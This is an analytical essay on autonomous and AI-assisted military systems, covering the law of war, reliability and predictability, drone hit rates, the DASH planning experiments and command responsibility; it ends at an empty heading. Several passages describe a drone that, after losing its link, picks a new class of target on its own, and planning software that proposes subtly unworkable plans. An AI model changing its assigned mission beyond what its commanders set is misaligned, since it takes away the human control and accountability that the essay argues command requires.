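# Human-machine interaction in military systems: operational value, reliability, predictability and command

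## What is being decided, and by whom

Human-machine interaction in military systems covers every point at which people shape, direct, supervise, stop or assess a military machine, from its design to the review after its use. The subject has grown with the number of machines that do part of the targeting, such as air defence guns that fire on incoming rockets, drones that recognise vehicles, and software that proposes targets to a headquarters. Armed forces want these machines because they are fast and keep soldiers out of danger. But the law of war holds commanders responsible for what their forces do, and commanders can hardly answer for a machine that does something other than what they ordered. Most disputes in the field come from the conflict between these two demands.

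Suppose a brigade's staff is offered a small attack drone. In normal use, a pilot watches its video over a radio link and approves each strike. The enemy jams radio links, so the manufacturer has added software that lets the drone finish its attack after the link fails. The staff must decide whether the brigade may use the drone and, if so, within what limits.

Machines close to this one exist. In January 2026, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, a BAE Systems drone with software from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems flew over a snowy test range, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the limits of the mission and pressed a button to start it. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission under 320, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous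 NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. The drone's selling point is that it does not need a radio link, but TechRadar reported that it stayed connected throughout, with a pilot on standby. The test therefore did not show how the drone behaves when the link is dead and an enemy is trying to deceive it, which is when the brigade would want it most. Scaleout cut the connection in a later demonstration, and the software kept detecting objects at full speed, but it was running on a computer in a laboratory and controlled no weapon.

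### Who picks the target

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. A person switches it on, and its sensors and software then look for anything that fits a general target profile. The user does not know which object the weapon will hit, or exactly where and when. The definition does not depend on how sophisticated the weapon is, and the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) notes that most such weapons in service ran on simple fixed rules. Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles until it detects a radar and then dives on it, dates from the 1990s.

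A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action for a person to accept or reject. The ICRC cites a 2017 survey that found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 were autonomous weapons by its definition, while 50 used automatic recognition only to advise an operator, who then decided. The counts are old, and both groups can use the same recognition software, either to draw a box around a tank on the pilot's screen or to release the explosive. The ICRC warned that a software upgrade could turn a remote-controlled weapon into an autonomous one.

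People in the field also classify systems by where the human stands relative to the "loop" of finding and attacking a target. With a person in the loop, someone must approve each attack. On the loop, someone can watch and veto. Out of the loop, nobody can do either once the system is running. The brigade's drone can change category within a single flight. The pilot is in the loop and approves the strike while the link holds, but is out of the loop once jamming cuts the link. Having the pilot supervise instead would not have helped. According to the ICRC, supervision requires awareness of the situation, enough time to step in and a mechanism for doing so. Jamming removes the mechanism and, because the video is also lost, most of the awareness.

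The loop labels leave out when a person last chose the target, which matters a good deal here. Suppose a pilot has already marked a particular vehicle when jamming cuts the link, and the drone keeps tracking that vehicle and hits it. In that case, a human chose the target. But if the same jamming cuts the link while the same drone is still searching, and the software picks one vehicle out of the class "armoured vehicles", the choice was made by software.

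States have argued over this boundary for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 members that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its expert group adopted a set of agreed elements by consensus on 4 September 2026 (United Nations, 2026). Shortly before the adoption, the chair read out the group's understanding of its description of an autonomous weapon. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of that session, whether a system fits the description depends on what it "is capable of", not on its design purpose or primary function. A group of targets that the attacking personnel have identified, such as a particular formation, differs from a class of targets within which the system chooses. On that reading, the drone that searches on its own is an autonomous weapon, and would probably remain one even if its manufacturer called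 the jamming mode a mere backup.

Turkey recorded a more permissive reading at the same session. It understood the text to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorised beforehand, and did not think human control had to be constant or direct in every phase. A staff that took this view could accept the searching drone as long as somebody had set the area it searched. The text is not binding, so both readings remain available.

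### Why people argue about "team"

Sellers and defence ministries often describe a drone and its pilot as a human-machine team. Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024), in *What, Why and When?*, a study for the Swiss defence procurement agency, object that the word comes from sociology, where a team is a set of people who depend on one another to reach a common goal. They think real teaming requires two-way communication, a shared understanding of the situation, and tasks that pass back and forth as circumstances change. In 2018 the British defence ministry described teaming more broadly, as the effective integration of people, AI and robotics into warfighting systems, which would cover any pilot whose drone has image recognition. They argue that the term is no use for analysis if every use of a machine counts as a team.

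They propose a scale that runs from tool to team. Project Maven, an American programme whose software flags objects in surveillance video, is near the tool end. The "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside a crewed one, is further along but still short of a team. A human factors specialist whom Rickli and colleagues interviewed did not accept the sociological test, because she or he thought machines differ too much from people for human teams to be a sensible standard. That seems fair as a point about engineering.

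Better software could in time meet the sociological objection, but not the one about responsibility. In 2018 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) affirmed that accountability cannot pass to machines and that policy should not anthropomorphise them. Unlike a soldier, a drone cannot face a court martial for going beyond orders. Yet the chair's summary in the *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) refers to a human-machine team, with the human keeping overall responsibility for coordination and decisions. The word "team" is acceptable in that limited sense, where people and machines divide one task between them. It does harm when it lets an officer write that "the drone decided to continue" after losing its link, because a developer wrote the rule for that situation and a commander accepted it.

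### Reliable and predictable

If the manufacturer tells the staff that the drone is 95 per cent reliable, they still don't know how predictable it is. The ICRC treats reliability as a measure of how often a system fails to work as intended, and predictability as knowledge of how the system will function in given circumstances of use, including the effects that will result. It distinguishes knowing the process by which the system works (predictability in the narrow sense) from knowing the outcome (the broad sense).

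An anti-personnel landmine may be reliable, going off every time something heavy enough presses on it. It is also predictable in the narrow sense that everyone understands the mechanism, but nobody knows who will step on it, or when.

A worn rifle that jams on one trigger pull in ten is unreliable but predictable. The soldier cannot count on getting a shot, but knows where the bullet will go if the rifle fires. In November 2026 the ICRC likewise contrasted "unpredictable" autonomous weapons with a bullet on its distinct path, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

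Unreliability and unpredictability call for different remedies. Using more weapons can make up for many reliability failures. If two rifles each independently jam one time in ten, both will jam together only once in a hundred attempts. Laying more mines doesn't help a commander predict who will step on them, and it puts more people at risk. The distinction is less clear when a failure is itself dangerous. If a drone malfunctions and flies into a house, that is a reliability failure, but sending another drone can't undo the harm.

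The 95 per cent figure may not hold for the brigade, because testers chose the range, the weather and the vehicles. The ICRC stresses that reliability and predictability depend on the environment and the complexity of the task as well as on the machine. For the Swedish mission, a rough calculation can use the speed of around 20 metres a second that Scaleout gave for a related demonstration. At that speed a drone covers 6.4 kilometres in 320 seconds, while a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 4.4 kilometres. If jamming cuts the link at launch, the commander's picture of the area may be more than five minutes old when the explosive falls, and a farm truck that was nowhere near the target can be standing beside it. The same failure rate would worry the staff far less over an empty stretch of sea.

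### Six points at which people decide

By the time the brigade staff makes its decisions, many other people have already settled much of what the drone will do. The 2018 report of the GGE on LAWS lists six "touch points" between humans and a weapon. The chair began with four, and delegations added the political stage at the start, training, and the assessment at the end. The report mostly leaves each state to decide which office is responsible for each phase, so the middle column below gives the usual holder of each decision.

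| Point | Who usually decides | What they settle for the jammed drone |
|---|---|---|
| Political direction before development | Defence minister | Whether the force wants weapons that can attack without a link |
| Research and development | Developer, with a lawyer reviewing the design | What the drone does when the link fails: return, land, follow a marked target or search for a new one |
| Testing, evaluation and certification | Tester, whose results the lawyer also needs | How often it strikes the wrong object, in which terrain and under what jamming |
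| Deployment, training, command and control | Commander, with the staff | Which units may use it, against what, where and for how long |
| Use and abort | Operator, under the commander's orders | Whether to launch now, and whether to call the attack off while the link lasts |
| Assessment after use | Commander and investigators | What it hit and why, and whether the limits should change |

National rules decide who must sign at which point, and the US directive on autonomy in weapons is the best-known example. International rules add little so far. In November 2026 the CCW's review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the conference left open whether the instrument will be binding. Until then, the minister in the first row answers mainly to existing law and to voters.

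Delegations in 2018 maintained that spreading control over so many points does not dilute responsibility, because accountability applies at all of them. That is hard to dispute as a principle, but in practice the early decisions can leave little for later ones to settle. One delegation presented an anti-tank artillery shell that releases two munitions, each of which scans a circle 200 metres across, attacks a vehicle if it detects one and otherwise destroys itself. The crew chooses the target area, but nobody can abort after release, which the designers had settled years before any crew fired the shell. The shell had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal review in two states, and the presenter argued that its precision gave it a smaller footprint than an ordinary explosive shell.

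A manufacturer could cite that shell as a precedent for the brigade's drone, since neither can be recalled at the end, but the drone searches a much larger area. Each of the shell's munitions searches about three hectares. A drone that searches for 200 seconds at 20 metres a second flies four kilometres. If its camera covers 100 metres to either side, which is probably a modest assumption, it searches some 80 hectares, roughly 25 times as much. The crew firing the shell can often say what stands in the area it searches, but the brigade staff would struggle to do so for the drone.

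### Value, and what value cannot buy

Armed forces' own caution may not keep unpredictable weapons out of use in wartime. Rickli and colleagues observe that armed forces have little incentive to field weapons they do not understand or fully control, or whose behaviour they cannot fully predict, and this holds in peacetime. But the same study reports Ukrainian losses of more than 10,000 drones a month. A staff facing such losses may well accept a drone whose behaviour it can predict only roughly, because the more predictable drones are lost before they reach their targets.

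Some limits therefore have to hold regardless of how useful the weapon is, and states disagree about where to put them. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that preceded the September agreement, would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects in attack as the law of war requires. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks for more. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. This would avoid cases such as a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and is back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. The restriction would allow attacks on the engineering vehicle on the Swedish range but not on a pickup truck.

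Command also limits which systems can be used, because only people may set or change a weapon's mission. A drone that loses its target and gives itself a new kind of target has broken that rule, however many tanks it destroys. The brigade staff must therefore decide when a system's operational value justifies fielding it, and which systems responsibility for command rules out whatever their value.

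## Working out what a machine partner is worth in combat

The brigade's drone is worth what it adds to the drones, guns and people the brigade already has, minus the harm and cost it brings. Sellers tend to quote only the gain, often measured against a weak alternative. So the staff should know what kinds of gain to look for before reading anyone's figures.

In 2020 France's armed forces minister asked the ministry's Defence Ethics Committee for advice on autonomous weapons. In its *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021), the committee gives a convenient checklist of five benefits. It attributes them to "partially autonomous" weapons, which can identify and engage targets only within limits that a commander has set.

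| Benefit | What the committee includes | What it could mean for the brigade |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Faster operations, attacks by many weapons at once, control of an area, work with allies | More drones in the air for each trained pilot |
| Pertinence | Handling masses of data, getting through strong defences | Reaching targets inside a jammed zone |
| Precision | Better strikes, less risk of error | Hitting the vehicle, and hitting the right one |
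| Protection | Soldiers' lives and health, defence of bases | Pilots who can stay further from the front |
| Permanence | Long action in any environment | Watching a road all night |

Some of these gains have little to do with autonomy. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and small drones and no infantry. According to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, this was the first fully unmanned operation. But people steered the robots by remote control throughout. The soldiers were safer because they worked from a distance, and the brigade could get that benefit without buying new software.

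Permanence depends on both the aircraft and its software. The V-BAT, an American reconnaissance drone that Ukraine tested in 2024, can fly for eight to ten hours, compared with one or two for smaller drones. The aircraft provides this endurance, but long flights would have been little use near Russian jammers if the software had not kept track of the drone's position without satellite navigation. On one mission the V-BAT flew 95 kilometres into contested territory and found an air defence battery, which rocket artillery then struck.

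The gain in numbers comes from software. Learning to fly a small attack drone by hand takes many hours. CSIS reported that training takes between 30 minutes and a day when software flies the final approach. One Ukrainian company sells the module for $50 to $100, so price is unlikely to stop the brigade from buying it.

### Speed as policy

American policy currently ranks speed above the other benefits. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), ordered it to become an "AI-first" fighting force and started seven projects to show how (US Department of War, 2026). One, Swarm Forge, pairs elite combat units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with and against AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) for work ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out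 strikes.

In his memo, Hegseth was unusually frank about accepting risk for the sake of speed. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the degree to which an AI system does what people intend. He named testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and asked for monthly figures on how quickly AI reaches users. He also asked for measures of its effect on missions, which is what the brigade staff would want to know. Deployment is much easier to measure, though, and an office that reports both every month will probably see its deployment figures change first.

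In September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) described it as the military's 12th combatant command, one of the top headquarters that run operations for a region or a function. Congress still has to approve it, and the target date is 1 October 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", which would give it control over people, money and purchasing as well as forces.

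His reasons were partly about cost. He said that cheap computing and commercial manufacturing have spread precise, low-cost weapons, and that the United States needs "both quality and quantity" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). He also said the lesson from Ukraine is that forces need to adapt quickly and that no single type of drone wins wars. Most of the evidence for armed drones comes from Ukraine, and the best-known figures are less well supported than their fame suggests.

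### Where the Ukrainian hit rates come from

Small first-person-view (FPV) attack drones, which a pilot steers through a live video feed, hit their targets 10 to 20 per cent of the time under manual control and 70 to 80 per cent with software that flies the final approach. With the software, the pilot still finds the target and locks on to it. The drone then flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres by itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025).

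This software should help because a drone can often lock on from a kilometre away, while portable Russian jammers protect a valuable vehicle only out to about 200 or 300 metres. The pilot's work is then over before the link fails. The software also removes a signal delay of two to three seconds, during which a truck at 50 kilometres an hour moves 28 to 42 metres, enough for a pilot to miss it even without jamming. One widely used system can cross jammed zones on the way to the target by holding height, speed and direction until the drone comes out on the other side, where the pilot can look for a target again.

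The size of the gain is less certain. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, supported the figures by saying that several interviewees from Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed they were correct. These interviewees are well informed, but some of them sell the software, and their agreement can't replace a trial. A "hit" here also means landing within a "reasonable radius", so a tank or trench is likely to be hit somewhere, but perhaps not at its weakest point.

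The baseline for the comparison varies even within the study. Front-line operators told Bondar that cheap FPV missions typically succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. The study's claim that guidance makes success "three to four times more likely" fits a baseline of 20 per cent. The gain would be seven- to eight-fold from a baseline of 10 per cent, and 1.4 to 2.7 times over a skilled pilot. Ukrinform's *Efficiency of FPV drone use by AFU, Russian forces* gives a Ukrainian military estimate of 20 to 40 per cent for both armies, which would make the gain 1.75 to 4 times. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), fragmentary data make firm conclusions hard to draw.

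A second report of the large gain comes from Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes one of the guidance modules. He told the Kyiv Independent that preliminary results from one brigade showed the hit rate rising from 20 to 80 per cent. CSIS also interviewed him, so the two sets of figures may share a source.

Some evidence points the other way. In 2025 Ukrainian soldiers tested the HX-2, an AI-equipped drone from the German company Helsing. DW summarised German press reports quoting soldiers who said that many of the drones crashed soon after take-off or could not fly, and that few hit their targets. Helsing disputes this. A guidance module adds nothing to a drone that crashes before it can attack, and a hit rate that counts only the drones that locked on to a target would leave out these earlier failures.

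The figures also grew as people repeated them. Breaking Defense reported that Ukraine hoped to put guidance on half of the drones it bought in 2025, about a million, and estimated that this would mean "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". If half of a fixed stock of drones becomes four times as likely to hit, total hits rise 2.5-fold (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4). A twelve-fold rise would need far more drones or a much larger effect from guidance.

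Even so, the spread of AI guidance suggests that the gain is real. Of the nearly two million drones that Ukraine contracted for in 2024, only about 10,000 are known to have had AI guidance, and in mid-2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* still found limited use on both sides. Since then, according to the website Trench Art, guidance has spread widely, first on FPV drones in 2025 and then on longer-range drones in 2026. An army at war that keeps buying a module has presumably found that it works, though we can't tell from its purchases whether the gain is two-fold or five-fold.

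A more basic limit for the brigade is that a pilot chose the target in every case these figures cover. The figures apply to a drone that finishes an attack on a marked vehicle after the link drops, but not to one that keeps searching for a target.

### Planning at machine speed

Software that proposes plans to a headquarters has a better documented record. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each, software teams spent about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for air battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft in a fight. The Air Force then compared the managers' work in simulated combat with and without the tools.

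| Experiment | Task | People alone | With software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Work out which actions are possible and allowed against something on the battlefield | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions, errors on a par with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose the best weapon for a target | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, not all of them workable |
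| DASH 3, September 2025 | Produce a whole plan of action | About 19 minutes, 48 per cent of plans viable | Under a minute, 97 per cent viable for the best tool |

The first experiment brought American and Canadian battle managers together with four company teams and one air force team. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, reports that the battle managers fought one scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. Because the software always came second, some of the improvement may come from practice. A group that ran both scenarios with only their usual tools would have shown how much. Practice alone seems unlikely to make anyone seven times faster, but it could easily affect the finding about errors.

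The speed-up in DASH 2 depends on how it is calculated. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, said the machines were 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude gave reporters the times in the table, which make the machine 120 times faster from start to finish. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) divided the times by the number of plans and got 400 times faster. All three numbers describe the same event, so a staff that hears one of them in a sales presentation should ask what it measures.

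Claude was also more cautious than the official release, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, which reported that the software was about as accurate as people. He said that some of the software's plans would not have worked and that the errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for a target under cloud. Catching such an error takes someone who knows the weapon and has time to check the plan.

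Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. About 70 per cent of one tool's solutions were valid, before a fix that the air force thought would have raised this above 90. The tools ranked their solutions, so nobody had to read all 300. But if the ranking did not separate good plans from bad ones, and a commander looked at the top three from a tool that is right 70 per cent of the time, the chance that all three were valid would be about one in three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Under these assumptions, the tool's value would depend almost entirely on how well it ranks, which the published results do not measure.

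*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports the most striking result, which came from the DASH 3 experiment. Six company teams and one air force team took part, with American, Canadian and British operators. The best software tool scored 97 per cent, and the people as a group scored 48 per cent. Part of that gap comes from comparing the best tool with the whole group of people. Ohlund explained the rest in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately set problems outside the participants' training, such as protecting a drifting navy ship, and gave them an hour. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The people and the software received the same 20 or so pages of unclassified briefing documents beforehand,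 but people forgot parts of them under pressure. The company behind the best tool had reworked every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative text so that its software could use them.

The DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, which had caused trouble in DASH 2, so organisers introduced its effects by hand, for instance by closing an airfield. It is therefore unclear from the 97 per cent result whether the tools had learned how cloud affects infrared sensors.

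Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that producing plans is one of 13 steps towards an order that units can carry out. As an illustration, if each step took 19 minutes, the whole process would take a little over four hours, and cutting one step to a minute would save about 7 per cent of that time. The air force hopes to build tools for the other 12 steps. Its experiments have continued in 2026, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no times or error rates for the latest one.

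The experiments do support the claim that software can track many more options than a tired staff can, at least when someone has prepared the data well. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start. Such software may be worth having in a brigade headquarters, even at a tenth of the advertised speed.

### A sum for the brigade's drone

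Even without trial data, the staff can work out what it would need to know. The following example uses illustrative numbers for 100 sorties into a jammed area.

Suppose a brigade is choosing between remotely controlled drones and drones with terminal guidance, meaning software that flies the end of the attack, and that 80 per cent of either type reach the target area. Under remote control, the link holds for 30 per cent of the drones that arrive, and the pilot hits the target with 70 per cent of those, so the chance of success is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168. With terminal guidance, 75 per cent of the drones that arrive lock on to the right object, and 80 per cent of those hit it, so the chance of success is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.48. Suppose also that the pilot never attacks the wrong object, but the guided drone does in 4 sorties out of 100, perhaps because its tracker loses a truck behind some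 trees and picks up another.

| Per 100 sorties (illustrative) | Remote control | Terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the area | 80 | 80 |
| Keep the link, or lock on to the right object | 24 | 60 |
| Hit the intended target | 16.8 | 48 |
| Attack a wrong object | 0 | 4 |

Guidance gains 31.2 successes for 4 wrong attacks, or 7.8 for each.

The calculation shows how easily a hit rate can mislead. The same remote-controlled drone succeeds in 17 per cent of launches and in 70 per cent of the attacks where the link holds. The guided drone's 80 per cent counts only drones that have already locked on, so a seller who compared it with the 17 per cent could claim a nearly five-fold gain. Measured per launch for both drones, the gain is a little under three-fold.

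The result also depends heavily on the jamming. If the link held 90 per cent of the time, remote control would succeed in 50.4 sorties out of 100, beating the guided drone with no wrong attacks. The two versions break even when the link holds about 86 per cent of the time, so a brigade in a sector with little jamming may not need the software. Drones can also avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, and Ukrinform reported that Russia has been expanding its use of such drones. Cables limit range and can snag, but if they held nine times in ten, the pilot would still choose the target and succeed at least as often as the guided drone.

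The assumption that pilots never err favors remote control. The brigade would have to fly about 286 remote-controlled sorties to match the guided drone's 48 successes. If pilots attack a wrong object in 1 sortie out of 100, those sorties would bring about 2.9 wrong attacks, compared with the guided drone's 4. Once the pilots' error rate passes 1.4 per 100 sorties, the guided drone makes fewer wrong attacks per success. The comparison then depends on two small error rates, which are among the hardest things for testers to measure.

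### Why the ratio cannot decide

Even if the staff trusts its numbers and considers 7.8 extra successes worth one wrong attack, it cannot approve the drone on that basis, because the law of war judges each attack separately. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that contains most of the rules on targeting, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. It also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage of that attack, so destroying thirty tanks elsewhere does not count as an advantage of attacking a bus.

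The ratio also counts each of the four wrong objects equally, whether it was a burnt-out tank or an ambulance. And it compares only two drones, while the treaty obliges planners to choose, from the feasible means, those that avoid or reduce harm to civilians. Flying 286 remote-controlled sorties in place of 100 guided ones may be feasible for a brigade with full stores but impossible for one running out of drones. Both brigades may be able to move the guided drone to an area without civilians.

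A wrong attack is not automatically a crime, because soldiers make honest mistakes and the law judges them by what they could reasonably have known. But a staff with a test report that shows four wrong attacks in 100 knows to expect such errors. It has to guard against them before launch by limiting the area, the hours or the types of target, and if no limit works, it must not use the drone.

The calculation is still useful, mostly for rejecting systems. Staff can work out on one sheet of paper that a drone adding two successes and one wrong attack per 100 sorties isn't worth the legal work.

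### Does full autonomy have any military value?

Florence Parly, then France's armed forces minister, wrote in *France's armed forces minister* (Parly, 2019) that the most autonomous weapons "have no operational interest" for a state whose forces obey international law, and that France would not deploy any. She was not sceptical of machines in general, and her article cites a program that beat a retired US Air Force pilot in a simulator and could react 250 times faster than a person.

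Russia took nearly the opposite view that year. In a working paper for the CCW's experts, *Potential opportunities and limitations of military uses of lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it argued that such weapons could do a task better than a human operator, and that they would make fewer errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state, aim more accurately and strike civilians by mistake less often.

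The two governments were partly talking about different machines. Parly meant weapons that work without any human supervision and can alter their mission or give themselves a new one. Russia meant uncrewed systems that carry out missions without an operator's involvement, whether or not they can change those missions. The brigade's searching drone falls between the two positions, and Parly's sentence does not rule it out. The ICRC would call the drone autonomous because it picks its own target. But if it stays within an area and a class of target that a commander has set, the French ethics committee would probably count it as a partially autonomous weapon, the category the committee credits with the five benefits.

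The argument about the weapons Parly did mean rests mainly on command, since a commander cannot plan around a weapon that may change its own task. Other states may not care about that. The French Ministry of Armed Forces committee thought it likely that an enemy state or terrorist group would use such weapons, and wanted France to keep researching defences against them, which implies that someone sees an operational interest in them. Parly could answer that the interest lies in not caring whom the weapon hits, which is why she limited her claim to states that obey the law. I would make a less absolute claim than hers. A weapon free to change its mission might destroy more targets, but a lawful commander could not count the extra ones as gains.

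Russia's argument about errors is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. The break-even point in the brigade's calculation was only 1.4 sorties out of 100 with attacks on wrong objects, and tired, frightened pilots may well do worse than that. But the argument can't be confirmed without measured error rates for machines that choose their own targets, and the public evidence doesn't include them. The Ukrainian figures cover hits on targets that pilots chose, and the DASH figures cover workable plans in a simulation.

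Another objection is that the gains are real but won't last, while the danger they bring will. The French committee's list of risks includes escalation caused by a faster pace of action, and the temptation to use such weapons too readily because they spare one's own soldiers. For example, two headquarters on either side of a ceasefire line might each have software that can propose a counter-strike within seconds. If a sensor on one side mistakes a flock of birds for drones, its commander may want ten minutes to check but approve the strike immediately, suspecting that the opposing commander won't wait. Once both sides have the software, neither has an advantage, and both have less time to catch such errors.

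Drone technology tends to lose its advantage in this way. CSIS noted that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, that encrypted software takes longer to copy, and that recognition software needs constant retraining as the enemy changes its decoys and camouflage.

One reply, made in Hegseth's memo, is that the enemy will build these systems anyway and the slower side will lose. This is a serious argument for having them but a weaker one for neglecting their faults, since a system that quickly strikes the wrong target can start the fight its owner wanted to avoid. Another reply is that people are too slow for some defensive tasks, such as shooting down incoming rockets, where the target also has nobody in it.

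I think the best reply is that fast planning can create time for judgement. If software produces a plan in one minute and a staff needs 19, the commander has 18 more minutes to check the sensor. Whether commanders use that time to check depends on what their superiors reward, and the Department of War has told its AI projects to report how short their operational cycles are.

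## What command and subordination require of a system

A drone can be worth its price and still be impossible to command. Command places obligations on both superiors and subordinates, which French law sets out in some detail. As the ethics committee of the French Ministry of Armed Forces recalled in its 2021 opinion, soldiers must obey their superiors and answer for how they carry out their missions. Superiors bear full responsibility for their orders and must ensure that their soldiers have the training they need. Superiors may not give unlawful orders, and subordinates may not carry them out.

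*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) takes up the distinction Australian doctrine makes between command and control. A commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and uses them to decide and lead. Control is narrower and concerns how subordinates carry out orders. A commander whose patrol has walked out of radio range still commands it but has little control over it. Armies tolerate this because the patrol reports when it can, and the commander can then change or cancel its mission.

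The brigade's drone only partly meets the requirements of subordination. It follows instructions more literally than a soldier would, but it will carry out an unlawful order unless someone has programmed it to refuse. Under jamming, it can neither report back nor receive an order to cancel.

### When the subordinate is a machine

Under the doctrine of superior responsibility, also called command responsibility, commanders answer for subordinates' crimes that they failed to prevent or punish, even if they ordered none of them. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to require commanders to prevent and report breaches of the law of war, teach their troops the rules and start proceedings against offenders. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors who knew of it, or should have known from the information they had, and did not take all feasible measures against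 it.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes this a crime that the court can try. Commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective command and control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them, or to refer them for investigation. China, Russia and the United States have not joined the Statute, and the United States has not ratified the Protocol, but the basic doctrine also binds states as customary law.

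Lawyers usually divide the doctrine of command responsibility into three elements: a relationship between superior and subordinate, knowledge, and a failure to prevent or punish. The relationship is the hardest to establish when a machine does the harm. In both treaties, the subordinates are people. The ICC tries only human beings, and a war crime normally requires intent and knowledge, which a drone does not have, so if a drone hits a bus, there may be no crime by a subordinate that the commander failed to prevent.

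The people who use a drone are still subordinates. If a company commander launches one over a market knowing that it cannot tell a bus from a troop carrier, and the brigade commander hears of the plan and does nothing, the ordinary doctrine of command responsibility applies without adjustment. It does not cover a case in which everyone behaved reasonably and the software still targeted the bus.

In the 2021 article *Command Responsibility*, Miller, a US Army lawyer, applies the doctrine to the weapon itself, arguing that commanders who fail to take the necessary measures against a weapon's inappropriate use of force may face criminal liability. This is a good account of what a commander ought to do, but it has a gap as criminal law. Article 86 refers to a breach "committed by a subordinate", and Miller does not explain how a weapon could commit one.

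The knowledge requirement carries over to machines more easily. Commanders must seek out reasonably available information, so they can't use a superior's assurance as an excuse if they should have known it was unreliable. For a machine, much of that information is in the test record, such as the four wrong attacks per 100 sorties in the brigade's earlier calculation. A captain who authorises one sortie accepts a 4 per cent risk of a wrong attack. If the sorties are independent, a brigade commander who authorises 100 of them faces a 98 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰). Commanders higher up the chain, who authorise more sorties, therefore have less basis for claiming that an error was unexpected.

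Critics object that a machine may do something nobody could have foreseen, which would leave no one to blame. Miller answers that a fault can be unforeseeable only once. If an unexpected fault sends a satellite-guided bomb astray, the result is a tragedy but probably not a violation. The commander must then find out why it happened, and risks prosecution for continuing to use the bombs without doing so. This answer works less well for software, because it is hard to say what counts as the same error. The manufacturer may have updated the program since, the enemy may have changed its decoys, or the earlier mistake may have happened in another brigade whose report never arrived. Miller accepts that investigators need to be able to reconstruct why the software acted as it did. Otherwise, commanders would have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

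Prevention is in some ways easier with machines than with soldiers, because an army can ground a whole type of drone in an afternoon and correct every copy with one update. Punishment still applies to the people who misused the drone.

How much a commander must do depends on what was possible. In 2018 the ICC's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose troops had committed crimes in the Central African Republic, partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to the limits on what a distant commander could investigate. A commander whose drone was out of contact might plead similar limits, but the plea would be weak if the brigade had chosen the drone because it works out of contact.

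### Command, subordination and the link

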